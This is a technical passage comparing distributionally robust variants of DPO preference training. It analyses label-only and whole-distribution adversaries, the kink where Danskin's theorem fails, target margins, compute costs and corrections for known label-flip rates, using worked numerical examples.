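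Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, put a Wasserstein ball around the training data. Their adversary can change the features of an example, and it pays for the distance moved. It can also flip the label, for which it pays a fixed cost κ. The worst-case loss is

λε + average of [ℓ + max(0, t − λκ)],

where ε is the radius, t is the model's score in favour of the recorded label, and λ is the price of a unit of the adversary's budget. The last term follows from the same identity as the DPO-PRO penalty. Flipping a label raises the loss by t and costs λκ, so the adversary flips only the labels whose score exceeds λκ.

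Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret κ as the amount of trust in the labels. As κ goes to infinity, label flips become impossible and the method becomes ordinary regularised logistic regression, which penalises the size of the weights. They point out that this common method assumes the recorded labels are exact, which they consider untenable in most applications. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) extends the result to a wider family of regression and classification models. DPO-PRO is at the opposite extreme from infinite κ, because it fixes the inputs and lets only the labels change.

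The label flips depend on using a Wasserstein distance. Li, Huang and So (2019) note in *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* that this distance can also compare distributions with different possible outcomes.

The adversary in the 2015 logistic-regression method has a single budget for the whole dataset, while the newer adversaries of Kim and colleagues and Jian and Yang have a separate allowance for each pair. Suppose a dataset has 100 hard-labelled pairs, all ordered correctly, ten with a margin of 5 and ninety with a margin of 1. An adversary that may flip each label with a probability of 10% raises the average loss by 0.14. If it could distribute the same total freely across pairs, still changing only labels, it would flip the ten most confident labels with certainty and raise the average loss by 0.50. Separate allowances prevent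 this concentration, so they give a milder worst case for the same expected number of flips.

### Danskin's theorem and the kink at zero

Training requires the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the model's parameters. Kim and colleagues calculate p̂ from the current margin, treat it as a constant, and take the gradient of the soft-label loss with p̂ in place of q. This shortcut ignores that p̂ depends on the model.

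They justify the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, which says that if a function is defined as a maximum and the maximum has exactly one solution, the function's gradient is the gradient calculated with that solution held fixed. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) give the same justification in the conference version of the work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. The theorem isn't needed to see that the shortcut is exact whenever the margin is not zero. The worst-case probability depends on the model only through the sign of the margin, so a small change to the model doesn't change that probability.

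The theorem's condition fails when the margin m is zero, as it is for every pair at the start of training. The two losses are then equal, so the expected loss is the same for every p, and every probability in the interval is a worst case. Kim and colleagues argue that the worst case is always unique because the expected loss is linear in p, but they overlook the case where that linear function is constant.

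The robust loss has a kink there. For the necklace pair, its slope is −0.345 just below zero and −0.055 just above, so no single gradient exists. This is a known limit of Danskin's theorem. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), for example, explains that the theorem's assumptions guarantee only directional derivatives, meaning a slope for each direction of movement. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem for convex losses, which applies here because the soft-label loss is convex in the margin. At a tie, any slope between those of the tied solutions is a valid subgradient, a substitute for the gradient at a kink. For the necklace pair, any slope from −0.345 to −0.055 is valid.

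A small step against a valid subgradient can raise the worst-case loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used a stronger reading of Danskin's theorem, in which a small step against the gradient at any worst case lowers that loss. Latorre and colleagues disputed this reading in 2023. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that when several worst cases tie, a step based on one of them can raise the loss because another becomes worse after the update.

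When the margin is zero, DPO-PRO's published formula uses the upper end of the label interval. For a label of 0.6 and a radius of 0.1, the upper end is 0.755, and the resulting gradient pushes the margin up. But the robust loss is already at its minimum at zero, and its slope just above zero is +0.055, so any increase in the margin raises the loss. With a label of 0.4 and the same radius, the formula gives 0.555, and the first update favours the first response although most people prefer the second.

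Even when the update's direction is right, its strength depends on which response the dataset lists first. The first update on the necklace pair has a strength of 0.345. If the dataset listed the short response first, the same votes would give a label of 0.3 and a strength of only 0.055.

A better rule for a single pair is to use the worst-case probability closest to 0.5. For the necklace pair this is 0.555, whose slope of −0.055 matches the true slope in the direction the margin moves. For labels of 0.6 and 0.4, the interval includes 0.5, so the gradient is zero and the margin does not change. Li and colleagues instead leave out the penalty's gradient at a tie, which is the same as using the original label. This removes the dependence on order, but a label of 0.6 would still move the margin away from its best value. Their analysis allows for kinks in the objective, so it does not need every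 step to lower the loss. Their proof that training approaches a nearly stationary point covers log-linear models, not neural networks.

The tie probably does little harm in practice. Few margins are exactly zero after the first update, and that update is small because Kim and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps. The kink can still affect training later, on pairs with labels near 0.5. The ordinary loss's gradient shrinks towards zero as the margin approaches its best value, but with a label of 0.6, the robust loss's slope jumps from −0.255 to +0.055 at a margin of zero, so updates can move the margin back and forth across zero. These movements get smaller as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

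## Does limiting the uncertainty to labels make training less conservative?

Kim and colleagues call DPO-PRO "significantly less conservative" than earlier distributionally robust versions of DPO, because its adversary cannot put weight on unlikely prompts and responses. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that preparing for such cases might slow improvement on the actual data.

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) supports the general idea with an example using normally distributed data, where knowing whether to expect a shift in the inputs or in the labels helps avoid over-conservative solutions. The benefit presumably depends on that knowledge being correct, since a method that is robust only to label errors does not protect against new prompts.

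"Less conservative" can mean that the adversary raises a given model's loss less, or that the trained model's margins end up closer to the margins implied by the labels. DPO-PRO is never more conservative in the first sense when both methods use the same radius and the same soft labels. It can be more conservative in the second sense, especially on pairs where opinion is almost evenly split.

### How much can the adversary raise the loss?

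Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, derive the worst case for a chi-squared ambiguity set. With the radius ρ defined as in DPO-PRO, which is twice their own, the worst-case loss is

average loss + √(ρ · variance of the loss).

The adversary gains by moving weight from low losses to high ones, so it gains more when the losses are more spread out. The formula is exact as long as no comparison gets a negative weight, which at a radius of 0.1 means that no loss can be more than 3.2 standard deviations below the average.

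The same formula gives the DPO-PRO penalty. The loss on a single pair takes one of two values, which differ by |m| and occur with probabilities q and 1 − q. Its standard deviation is s = √(q(1 − q))·|m|, and multiplying this by √ρ gives the penalty on the margin.

Neither paper compares the two penalties, but the comparison follows from a standard identity, the law of total variance. The variance of the loss over the whole dataset is the average variance within pairs, which comes from uncertain labels, plus the variance between pairs, which arises because some pairs have a higher expected loss than others. If L is the soft-label loss of a pair, then

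label-only penalty = √ρ · (average of s),

whole-distribution penalty = √ρ · √(average of s² + variance of L).

The label-only penalty is never larger than the second penalty, because the average of s is at most the square root of the average of s², and the variance of L can only add to the second penalty. The two are equal only if every pair has the same s and the same L.

The ordering also holds at radii too large for these formulas. Suppose an adversary keeps the mix of pairs fixed and shifts each pair's label distribution by a distance of at most ρ. The distance between the old and new distributions over the whole dataset is the average of these distances, so it is also at most ρ. The whole-distribution adversary can therefore make any change the label-only adversary can. The same reasoning works for KL divergence and total variation.

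In this example, the necklace pair has a soft label of 0.7 and a margin of 1. A second pair, of answers to a debugging prompt, has a soft label of 0.9 and a margin of −1, so the model ranks it wrongly. The radius is 0.1.

| | Necklace pair | Debugging pair |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label q | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Margin m | 1 | −1 |
| Soft-label loss L | 0.613 | 1.213 |
| Standard deviation from the label, s | 0.458 | 0.300 |
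| Worst-case label, label-only | 0.555 | 0.995 |
| Worst-case label, whole distribution | 0.532 | 0.949 |
| Worst-case weight, whole distribution | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The average of s is 0.379, so the label-only penalty is √0.1 × 0.379, or 0.120. The variance within pairs averages 0.15 and the variance between pairs is 0.09, so the whole-distribution penalty is √(0.1 × 0.24), or 0.155. Restricting the adversary to labels cuts the penalty by about a quarter here.

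The whole-distribution adversary gets part of its advantage by raising the weight of the debugging pair from 0.50 to 0.60. This hardly seems conservative, because the model gets that pair wrong and the extra weight makes it learn the right answer faster. The label-only adversary also speeds up this correction by raising the label to 0.995.

The weight that unlikely prompts can receive depends on the distance. In the chi-squared worst case of Gotoh and colleagues, the probability of a comparison is multiplied by 1 + √ρ·z, where ρ is the radius and z is the number of standard deviations by which the comparison's loss exceeds the average. At a radius of 0.1, a comparison five standard deviations above the average becomes about 2.6 times as likely. A kind of prompt with such losses that made up one in a thousand comparisons would make up fewer than three in a thousand after the reweighting. This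 is a mild form of the problem Kim and colleagues describe.

Their argument is much stronger for total variation. Gotoh and colleagues show that, at small radii, the total-variation penalty depends only on the difference between the highest and lowest loss, however rare the highest loss is. With a radius of 0.1 and one comparison with a loss of 5.0, the adversary can raise the average loss by nearly 0.5 if at least a tenth of the losses are close to zero. The label-only penalty is the radius times the average absolute margin, which is 0.1 if that average is 1. Adding one extreme comparison to a large dataset barely changes the average.

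### How far does DPO-PRO pull back the margins?

A smaller penalty can still have a large effect on what the model learns. For DPO-PRO, the effect on a single pair follows from the slope of the robust loss, σ(m) − q + c for positive margins and σ(m) − q − c for negative ones, where c is the most that the adversary can move the label. Setting the slope to zero gives the target margin:

log-odds of q − c, if q − c is above 0.5;

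log-odds of q + c, if q + c is below 0.5;

zero otherwise.

So DPO-PRO pulls the label towards 0.5 by c and then trains on the result, and if the pull would take the label past 0.5, it stops there. The target is zero when |q − ½| is at most c. With c = √(ρq(1 − q)), squaring both sides and solving for q gives

|q − ½| ≤ ½·√(ρ/(1 + ρ)).

Kim and colleagues do not calculate target margins. The next table applies the formula to the three radii they used on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of comparisons.

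| Soft label q | Soft-label DPO | ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.14 |
| Labels with a zero target | 0.50 only | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

At a radius of 0.1, the necklace pair loses about three-quarters of its target margin. A pair on which 64% of people prefer the first response has a target of zero, so the model learns nothing from it about which response is better. The pair can still affect training if updates on other pairs move its margin away from zero, because the loss then pulls the margin back to its value under the reference model.

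Small samples of votes can justify this much caution. In their public-health experiment, Kim and colleagues asked a judge model about each pair ten times, so the labels were multiples of 0.1 before they added noise. A radius of 0.1 gives a 6–4 vote a target of zero. If the judge were equally likely to choose either response, ten votes would split 6–4 or more unevenly about three times in four, so a 6–4 vote is very weak evidence of a preference. At a radius of 0.3, the largest in the conference version by Kim and colleagues, labels between 0.26 and 0.74 have a zero target, which includes 7–3 votes. But the radius is the same for every pair, however many votes it has, so a radius of 0.1 also gives a 600–400 vote a target of zero, even though that vote is strong evidence of a real majority.

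Total variation also sets the target to zero for a range of soft labels. Here c equals the radius ρ, so the range includes every label within ρ of 0.5. With a radius of 0.1, it runs from 0.40 to 0.60, which is narrower than the chi-squared range at the same numerical radius. For confident labels, however, total variation is more conservative. It lowers a label of 0.99 to 0.89, which gives a target of 2.1, compared with 3.1 under chi-squared.

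### Can whole-distribution training be less cautious?

The whole-distribution adversary treats doubtful pairs differently. Take soft labels of 0.7 and 0.9 again, with a chi-squared radius of 0.1, and suppose the model is flexible enough to set each margin separately. Finding the lowest worst-case loss numerically gives these margins:

| Training | Margin for q = 0.7 | Margin for q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
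| Soft-label DPO | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Label-only, ρ = 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| Whole distribution, ρ = 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.25 |

Whole-distribution training reduces the clearer pair's margin more than DPO-PRO does, but it leaves the doubtful pair with more than twice the margin it has under DPO-PRO. This is because DPO-PRO's adversary uses its full allowance on every pair, however small the margin, while the whole-distribution adversary uses a single budget where it raises the loss most. Using that budget on a pair with a small margin raises the loss little, because the two possible labels have nearly the same loss.

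When a pair's margin is exactly zero, changing its label does not change its loss. As long as losses differ elsewhere in the dataset, the whole-distribution method therefore leaves the label at q, and training still moves the margin in the direction the majority prefers. As a result, this method's target margin is zero only when the label is exactly 0.5.

Limiting the uncertainty to labels makes the worst-case loss less conservative at a given radius, but it does not always make the model learn less conservatively. DPO-PRO is the more cautious method on pairs where preferences are almost evenly split. A developer may want this caution if those pairs reflect taste and the model has no reason to favour either response. It is a drawback if the small majorities are real and the developer wants the model to learn them.

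Real networks can't set each margin separately. One network has to fit all the pairs, so giving more weight to a few hard ones can worsen its fit to the rest. Kim and colleagues' concern about slow improvement on ordinary data applies in this case, which the two-pair calculation leaves out.

### What changes with one hard label per pair?

The comparison so far assumed that both adversaries start from the same soft labels, but in the published methods they often don't. DPO-PRO takes soft labels as input, while Xu and colleagues define KLDPO for a dataset in which each pair of responses has one labeled winner.

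When each pair has one hard label, neither adversary can flip a label under a KL or chi-squared constraint. The whole-distribution adversary can still reweight the pairs, but DPO-PRO's adversary can only change labels, so DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO.

The easy and hard pairs from the earlier example have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, and each has a hard label. A whole-distribution chi-squared adversary with a radius of 0.1 changes their weights from 0.50 each to 0.34 and 0.66, which raises the average loss by 0.28. The DPO-PRO penalty is zero, so label-only training is less conservative here only because it offers no protection.

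The reweighting doesn't protect against wrong labels either. It prepares the model for a different mix of comparisons, such as one with more debugging prompts, but assumes that every recorded winner is correct. It also doesn't limit confidence, because each hard label pushes its margin up and a positive weight can't reverse that push. A model flexible enough to fit every pair would still have an infinite target margin on each one, as under plain DPO. With these distances, neither approach gives a finite target to a developer worried about overconfidence from single votes.

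Total variation does allow flips, although the version that Mandal and colleagues implemented for whole distributions only reweights the comparisons in a batch. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, apply total variation to the label alone. Their data consist of rankings of several responses, and they prove that the robust loss is

(1 − ρ) · loss on the recorded ranking + ρ · loss on the worst possible ranking.

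With two responses, this is the loss that Jian and Yang use for hard labels, with a flip weight of 1. For a radius below 0.5, its target margin is

log((1 − ρ)/ρ).

The listwise paper proves the first formula, and setting the slope to zero gives the target. The target is 2.9 for a radius of 0.05 and 2.2 for a radius of 0.1. Plain DPO has no finite target on these pairs, so the method is far more cautious than DPO. That caution is useful if about one label in ten is wrong, but the target is the same however clear the right answer is.

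Label-only robustness can also involve the kind of unlikely case that Kim and colleagues want to avoid. Wu, Qian and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining response. They show that the ranking with the highest loss is always the reverse of the model's current order. Suppose the model gives four responses scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the recorded ranking agrees. The loss on that ranking is 1.2. Swapping the last two responses raises it to 2.2, and reversing the whole list raises it to 7.2. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary adds 0.6 to the loss by assuming a 10% chance of complete reversal. An annotator is much more likely to confuse two similar responses than to reverse all four.

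### Do the methods use equal radii in practice?

Developers tune each method separately, so they have no reason to give two methods the same radius. In the first two-pair example, a whole-distribution radius of 0.06 gives the same penalty as a label-only radius of 0.1. A developer who found the original whole-distribution penalty too strong could lower the radius to 0.06.

The published comparisons differ in how the settings were chosen. Kim and colleagues ran Dr. DPO with the settings its authors recommended and tried several radii for DPO-PRO. Wu, Qian and colleagues chose the settings of the competing methods in separate searches on held-out data. For KLDPO they chose a temperature of 1.00, at least ten times what Xu and colleagues had used on Llama models. Because a higher temperature makes the weights more even, KLDPO was much less conservative in the later test.

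The radius also doesn't reliably predict how a trained model behaves. Kim and colleagues found that larger radii were "not consistently more conservative" on their public-health task. They suggest that noisy labels and overfitting may explain this, but say the exact cause is hard to identify.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose a better basis for choosing a radius. They note that critics often call robust optimization too conservative, and that this criticism is hard to answer without measuring how much protection the caution provides. They recommend plotting average cost against sensitivity to errors over a range of radii. In preference training, each method would have its own curve, and the less conservative method would be the one that loses less performance on clean labels for the same protection. This comparison needs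 a shared measure of protection, because a solution can be robust by one measure and fragile by another, as Gotoh and colleagues also show.

Wu, Qian and colleagues tested one part of such a comparison, how much robustness reduces performance when labels are clean. They trained two Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, and measured how well each model's ranking of the responses matched the reference ranking. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship.

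| Training on clean labels | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.298 | 0.316 |
| Whole distribution, total variation | 0.282 | 0.338 |
| Whole distribution, KLDPO | 0.277 | 0.331 |
| Plain listwise training | 0.288 | 0.362 |
| Label-only listwise, ρ = 0.05 | 0.276 | 0.347 |
| Label-only listwise, ρ = 0.10 | 0.284 | 0.340 |

The fairest comparison is between each robust method and its own non-robust version, since listwise training uses more of the data than DPO does. On the smaller model, every robust method scored slightly lower than its non-robust version, but the label-only methods lost less (0.004 and 0.012) than the whole-distribution methods (0.016 and 0.021). On the larger model, both whole-distribution methods scored higher than DPO, by 0.022 and 0.015, while the label-only methods lost 0.015 and 0.022. These differences are small and have no error bars. They also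 concern rankings and total variation, so they do not test DPO-PRO itself. Still, there is no sign here that restricting the adversary to labels consistently reduces how much robust training lowers scores once developers have tuned each method.

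## How much computation does each approach need?

Label-only robustness adds almost no work to a training step because it reuses numbers that DPO already computes. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier robust versions of DPO for their "high computational cost". This criticism is fair for methods that penalise gradients or search for harmful changes to the text, but it hardly applies to methods like Dr. DPO that only reweight pairs. DPO-PRO can add more work before training, when developers collect soft labels, than during it.

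### The work in one training step

A DPO step runs both responses of each pair through the model being trained and through the reference model to get their probabilities. A backward pass through the model being trained then computes how each parameter affects the loss. A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The two forward passes and one backward pass would then take as much arithmetic as four forward passes, or about 8 trillion operations for a model with one billion parameters and a pair with 1,000 tokens (word pieces) in total.

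DPO-PRO adds about ten. The two possible losses differ by exactly the margin, so the model does not have to process the pair again with the label reversed. The coefficient √(ρq(1 − q)) does not depend on the model, so a developer can calculate it once per pair before training. The KL version needs a numerical search only to find the two ends of each label's interval, which also stay fixed throughout training. The only extra step in the ranking method of Wu, Qian and colleagues is sorting each list's scores.

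The table gives rough counts for all the methods, based on the same rule of thumb.

| Method | Addition to a plain DPO step | Units per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | none | 4 |
| DPO-PRO | a few operations per pair | 4 |
| Dr. DPO | a different average over the batch | 4 |
| KLDPO | a weight for each pair in the batch | 4 |
| Total-variation robust DPO | a small optimization problem per batch | 4 |
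| WDPO | a penalty on the loss's gradient | about 7 |
| TPO with K search steps | a search for the worst prompt embedding | about 4 + 4K |

Dr. DPO's change to the average takes about one line of code, and KLDPO needs slightly more. When several processors share a batch, each handles only a few pairs, so weights based on those pairs alone would be very noisy. Xu and colleagues therefore collect the losses from all processors before computing the weights. Their Llama batches had 128 pairs, so this adds 128 numbers per batch to the communication. That is far less than the gradients the processors already exchange, which contain one number per parameter. Fixing KLDPO's temperature saves little computation, because finding the exact λ for a given radius would only take a one-dimensional search over the same 128 losses.

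Mandal and colleagues compute their total-variation weights with cvxpy, a general-purpose optimization library. Sorting the losses would give the same weights. Neither approach needs another pass through the model.

WDPO needs more computation because its penalty depends on the size of a gradient. Training has to calculate how the loss changes with the input embeddings, and then how the size of that gradient changes with the model's parameters. The forward pass and the first gradient each take about one unit of computation, working backwards through both takes four, and the reference model takes one, for a total of about seven. The intermediate results of the first gradient also have to stay in memory until the second is finished. Xu and colleagues left WDPO out of their largest test because they lacked the resources.

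TPO, Jian and Yang's method for guarding against several shifts at once, searches for a small change to the prompt's embeddings that raises the loss. It starts from the original prompt and takes K gradient ascent steps. Each step runs both the policy and the reference model on the altered prompt and computes a gradient, so it takes about as much computation as a whole DPO step. Because the prompt changes, developers also can't save time by storing the reference model's probabilities in advance, as they can with plain DPO.

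Jian and Yang measured these costs by training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback with two H100 processors:

| Parts of TPO in use | Extra training time compared with DPO |
|---|---|
| User groups | 3.5 minutes |
| User groups and prompts | 13.8 minutes |
| User groups, prompts and labels | 14.9 minutes |

Subtracting the run times gives 10.3 minutes for the prompt search and 1.1 minutes for the label part. The label part adds only one comparison and one multiplication per pair, which should take less time than that, so most of the 1.1 minutes is probably ordinary variation between runs. The group part needs no extra passes through the model, but it calls cvxpy at every step, which may explain much of its 3.5 minutes. Jian and Yang used one uphill step in their tests on emotional text and do not state how many the timed run used.

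Kim and colleagues are right that the exact whole-distribution problem is often intractable. The published methods do not solve it exactly, and most use an approximation that takes little computation, so they usually lose accuracy rather than take longer to train.

### Why small batches are a problem for reweighting

The correct weights depend on the losses in the whole dataset, but a training step uses only one batch. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of the earlier easy and hard pairs, with losses of 0.2 and 2.0. With β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss over the full dataset is 0.74, and the ordinary average is 1.10. If training uses batches of two, half the batches contain two pairs with equal losses, and reweighting has no effect on them. The Dr. DPO loss then averages 0.92, halfway between the two values. With batches of 64, it averages 0.744, so the error nearly disappears. Small batches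 make KLDPO's worst-case loss too low instead. With λ = 1, it is 1.46 over the full dataset, but batches of two give an average of 1.28.

Total variation is more sensitive, because a single comparison with a loss of 5 can raise the worst-case average loss by about 0.5 at a radius of 0.1. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 has such a loss and the rest have losses near zero. A batch of 64 contains such a comparison only about 6% of the time, so the adversary raises a batch's average loss by about 0.03 on average. A batch would need about 3,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of containing one.

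Larger batches need more memory, so developers often split a batch into pieces that fit on their hardware. They can then calculate the weights within each piece, which brings the error back, or run the model once beforehand to collect all the losses, which adds another unit of computation per pair.

DPO-PRO avoids this problem because the worst-case label for one pair does not depend on any other pair. Kim and colleagues trained with batches of two on a single 40-gigabyte processor. They also used Dr. DPO as a baseline in these experiments. If Dr. DPO calculated its weights over two pairs as well, it was much less effective than intended.

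### How many examples does training need?

Theorists compare training methods by sample complexity, the number of examples a method must process to get within ε of the lowest possible loss. Halving ε takes four times as many examples if this number grows as ε⁻², and 16 times as many if it grows as ε⁻⁴.

Wu, Qian and colleagues prove a bound of order ε⁻² for their label-only ranking method, which includes pairs as a special case. They compare it with the bound Mandal and colleagues proved for total-variation robust DPO, which is of order ε⁻⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both methods need about ε⁻² steps, so the difference comes entirely from batch size. The label-only gradient is correct on average even for a batch of one, while total-variation robust DPO needs batches of about ε⁻² examples to keep the batch error small.

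If all the constants in the bounds are set to one, both methods take 100 steps to reach an error of 0.1. The label-only method uses 100 examples in total, while the total-variation method needs batches of about 650 and uses 65,000. For an error of 0.01, the totals are 10,000 and more than a billion. The real constants are different, so only the growth in these totals as the error shrinks is meaningful.

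The bounds give a sufficient number of examples, which may be more than necessary, so a better proof or algorithm might reduce the ε⁻⁴ factor. But the total-variation bound looks too low for some datasets, because it has no term for how rare the highest losses are. In the example with one high loss in 1,000, that rarity largely determined the batch size needed.

Xu and colleagues study how fast the error in the learned parameters shrinks as the dataset grows. In their bounds, halving this error takes four times as many comparisons for plain DPO and 16 times as many for KLDPO and WDPO. Jian and Yang prove the same slow rate for TPO, based on the size of its smallest user group, and the rate does not depend on which kinds of uncertainty are large. The slow rate may therefore come from the method of proof, rather than from whole-distribution robustness needing more data. Xu and colleagues say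 that finding a better proof is an open problem.

All these results assume a log-linear model, in which fixed features describe each prompt and response and training learns only the weight of each feature. The DPO loss is then convex, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The DPO-PRO loss is also convex here, so the ε⁻² argument should apply to it too. Real language models also learn the features themselves, and their losses are not convex. Mandal and colleagues note that their analysis of batch error still holds for more complex reward models, but that without further assumptions it guarantees only that training approaches a point where the loss stops improving, which may not be the best one.

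The bounds also assume training continues until it reaches a chosen ε, whereas developers usually go through a fixed dataset once or a few times, with whatever batch size their hardware allows. The theory gives a good reason to prefer label-only methods when batches must be small, but it can't be used to predict how many hours a training run will take.

### Costs outside training

DPO-PRO needs soft labels, and producing them can take more computation than the method saves. Kim and colleagues' public-health task had 190 prompts with 50 response pairs each. At ten judge queries per pair, soft labels required 95,000 queries, whereas hard labels would have required 9,500.

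If the judge were the same size as the model in training, the nine extra queries would take about nine units of computation per pair. WDPO's penalty takes about three extra units each time training goes through the data, so the queries would take about as much computation as three passes with the penalty. They would take less if the judge could reuse its processing of identical text, but reuse is harder if the developer shuffles the order of the responses to reduce bias.

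Developers can often get soft labels with less computation. On UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues used a reward model, which scores each response only once. A judge model can also produce a soft label in one query, either as a numerical score or from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. With human annotators, ten votes cost about ten times as much as one. The label-only methods of Jian and Yang and of Wu, Qian and colleagues start from hard labels, as do KLDPO and WDPO, so they avoid the computation and expense of getting soft labels.

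Every robust method also has at least one setting to choose, and testing another value usually means training another model. Kim and colleagues tried three radii on UltraFeedback, so their search took three times as much computation as one run, far more than the penalty itself adds. Dr. DPO, KLDPO, WDPO and total-variation robust DPO each have one main robustness setting, so a similar search would take about as many runs. For TPO, Jian and Yang list between two and five candidate values for each of five settings. Testing every combination would take 640 runs, or five runs with only the label part switched on.

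## How does this differ from correcting labels for a known error rate?

An older approach to label noise assumes that every label has the same probability ε of recording the wrong winner, whatever the prompt and responses are. Two variants of DPO make this assumption: conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, and robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. rDPO uses ε to estimate what the loss would have been on correct labels and, despite its name, has no adversary.

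cDPO makes the model less confident than plain DPO does, while rDPO makes it more confident. Like cDPO, label-only robustness makes the model less confident.

### Three changes to one loss

When a hard label marks the first response as preferred, the DPO loss is ℓ₁ = log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, and the loss on the reversed label is ℓ₁ + m. All three methods combine these two losses, so each method's loss is the DPO loss plus a term that depends on m.

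cDPO uses label smoothing, which replaces the hard label with a soft label of 1 − ε. Its loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ₁ + ε·(ℓ₁ + m) = ℓ₁ + ε·m.

Total-variation robustness with radius ρ, in the form Jian and Yang use for hard labels, gives

ℓ₁ + ρ·max(m, 0).

rDPO subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε)·ℓ₁ − ε·(ℓ₁ + m)] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ₁ − ε·m/(1 − 2ε).

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. Suppose the correct label is "first". With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is right, and the rDPO loss is ℓ₁ − ε·m/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε the recorded label is wrong, and the loss is ℓ₁ + m + ε·m/(1 − 2ε). The average of the two losses, weighted by these probabilities, is ℓ₁. This works only if ε is below one half.

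The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards the recorded winner, with ε and ρ both set to 0.2. A negative number means the loss pulls the margin back.

| Training | Term added to the DPO loss | Push at m = −1 | Push at m = 1 | Push at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | none | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| cDPO | +0.2·m | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| Total variation | +0.2·max(m, 0) | 0.73 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
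| rDPO | −0.33·m | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

cDPO and total variation differ only when the model ranks the pair against the label, where cDPO corrects the model more slowly. Both have a target margin of 1.39 on a single hard label.

rDPO has no finite target on a single label. Its push never drops below 0.33, so the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. A model that can memorise individual labels would therefore overfit more under rDPO than under DPO. The correction is valid for an average over many labels, so it depends on the model carrying over what it learns from one pair to similar pairs.

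### An example with known flips

Suppose 90% of people prefer the first response, and a faulty interface reverses one vote in five. The recorded share for the first response is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With enough votes, the methods aim for these values:

| Training | Probability it aims for | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Plain DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
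| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Total variation, radius 0.2 around 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

Only rDPO recovers the true preference. The 0.74 already includes the flipped votes, and cDPO counts them again by smoothing. As a result, cDPO's target is what plain DPO would learn if the interface reversed one vote in five a second time. Smoothing does make sense for a single label, which may well be wrong.

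The total-variation interval runs from 0.54 to 0.94, which includes the true value of 0.90, but the adversary picks 0.54. Jian and Yang's method puts the ball around each recorded vote instead of around their average. The adversary then changes only the votes that agree with the model, so the target margin is 0.37.

### Which errors suit which method?

Random flips always move the recorded probability towards 0.5. If p is the true probability and q the recorded one, then

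q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)·(p − ½).

A developer who knows the error rate ε therefore knows both the size and the direction of the error. Debiasing is the right method because the developer has no reason to prepare for an error in the opposite direction.

The rDPO correction can be badly wrong when errors come from something other than random flips. Suppose only 55% of people prefer the long necklace answer, but a judge model biased toward length gives it 74% of its votes. With ε = 0.2, rDPO would raise this to 90% and make the bias worse. The total-variation target of 54% is close to the truth, although a different bias or radius could give a worse match. The 74% could also be accurate, if people are divided and nobody made a mistake. Plain DPO would then be right, and rDPO would be overconfident. The votes look the same in all these cases, so the developer needs outside information about the flip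 rate, for example from rechecking a sample of labels.

Overestimating the rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the interface reverses 10% of votes, the recorded share is 0.82. If the developer corrects this with ε = 0.2, the result is a probability of 1.03, which is impossible, and the target margin becomes infinite. If the real rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the correction gives 0.80 and a target of 1.39, which is too low but better than plain DPO's 1.05.

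Small samples cause the same problem. With ε = 0.2, the target is infinite whenever the recorded share is 80% or more. If each recorded vote has a 0.74 probability of favoring a response, that response's share of ten votes will reach 80% about half the time. The correction also magnifies sampling error by a factor of 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and 5 at ε = 0.4.

Rankings add another difficulty because four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, and a single error rate does not determine which wrong order an annotator would record. Exact debiasing would need a probability for each kind of mistake, while the robust ranking loss of Wu, Qian and colleagues needs only an upper limit on the total probability of a mistake.

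### Tests with deliberately flipped labels

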